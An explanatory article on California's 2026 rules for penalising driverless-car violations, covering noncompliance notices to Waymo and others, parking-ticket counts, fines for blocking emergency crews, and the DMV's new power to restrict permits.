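Until July 2026, California police had no way to ticket a car with no driver, as two officers in San Bruno discovered when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn. Since 1 July, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the California Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might have hurt someone, according to the department's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

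The notice carries no set penalty. The police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department relies on the company to report its own violations. The department can ask for video and records of the car's speed, steering and braking, which should help it tell a misread sign from a deliberate choice in the software. Neither the department nor the companies seem to have published a count of the notices, so it is too early to say whether the notices have changed how the cars drive.

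Parking tickets provide a longer record, and their number has risen. Waymo got 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fleet has grown a lot, which explains some of the increase. But the article also reports that 577 of the tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39, and Waymo could prevent most of those by changing its map. The fines, at about $115 each, may have given it little reason to act quickly.

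Penalties for obstruction are arriving more slowly. In July, NHTSA told companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). California now requires companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) explains that another state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews. But Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the law applies only after 30 minutes. A company whose car held up an ambulance for 20 minutes could therefore avoid a fine under this law even if the delay led to a death.

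The department's new power to restrict a permit may matter more than any fine. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a safety driver. The freeway ban of November 2026 is one such restriction, and it let Waymo's cars keep driving elsewhere.

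To get a restriction lifted, a company has to submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. Suppose Waymo, which had been reporting a closed-lane incident every 3.6 days, returned to freeways with safety drivers and the same weekly mileage. By the rule of three, it would need 11 days without an incident to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 109 such days to show that it had fallen by 90%.
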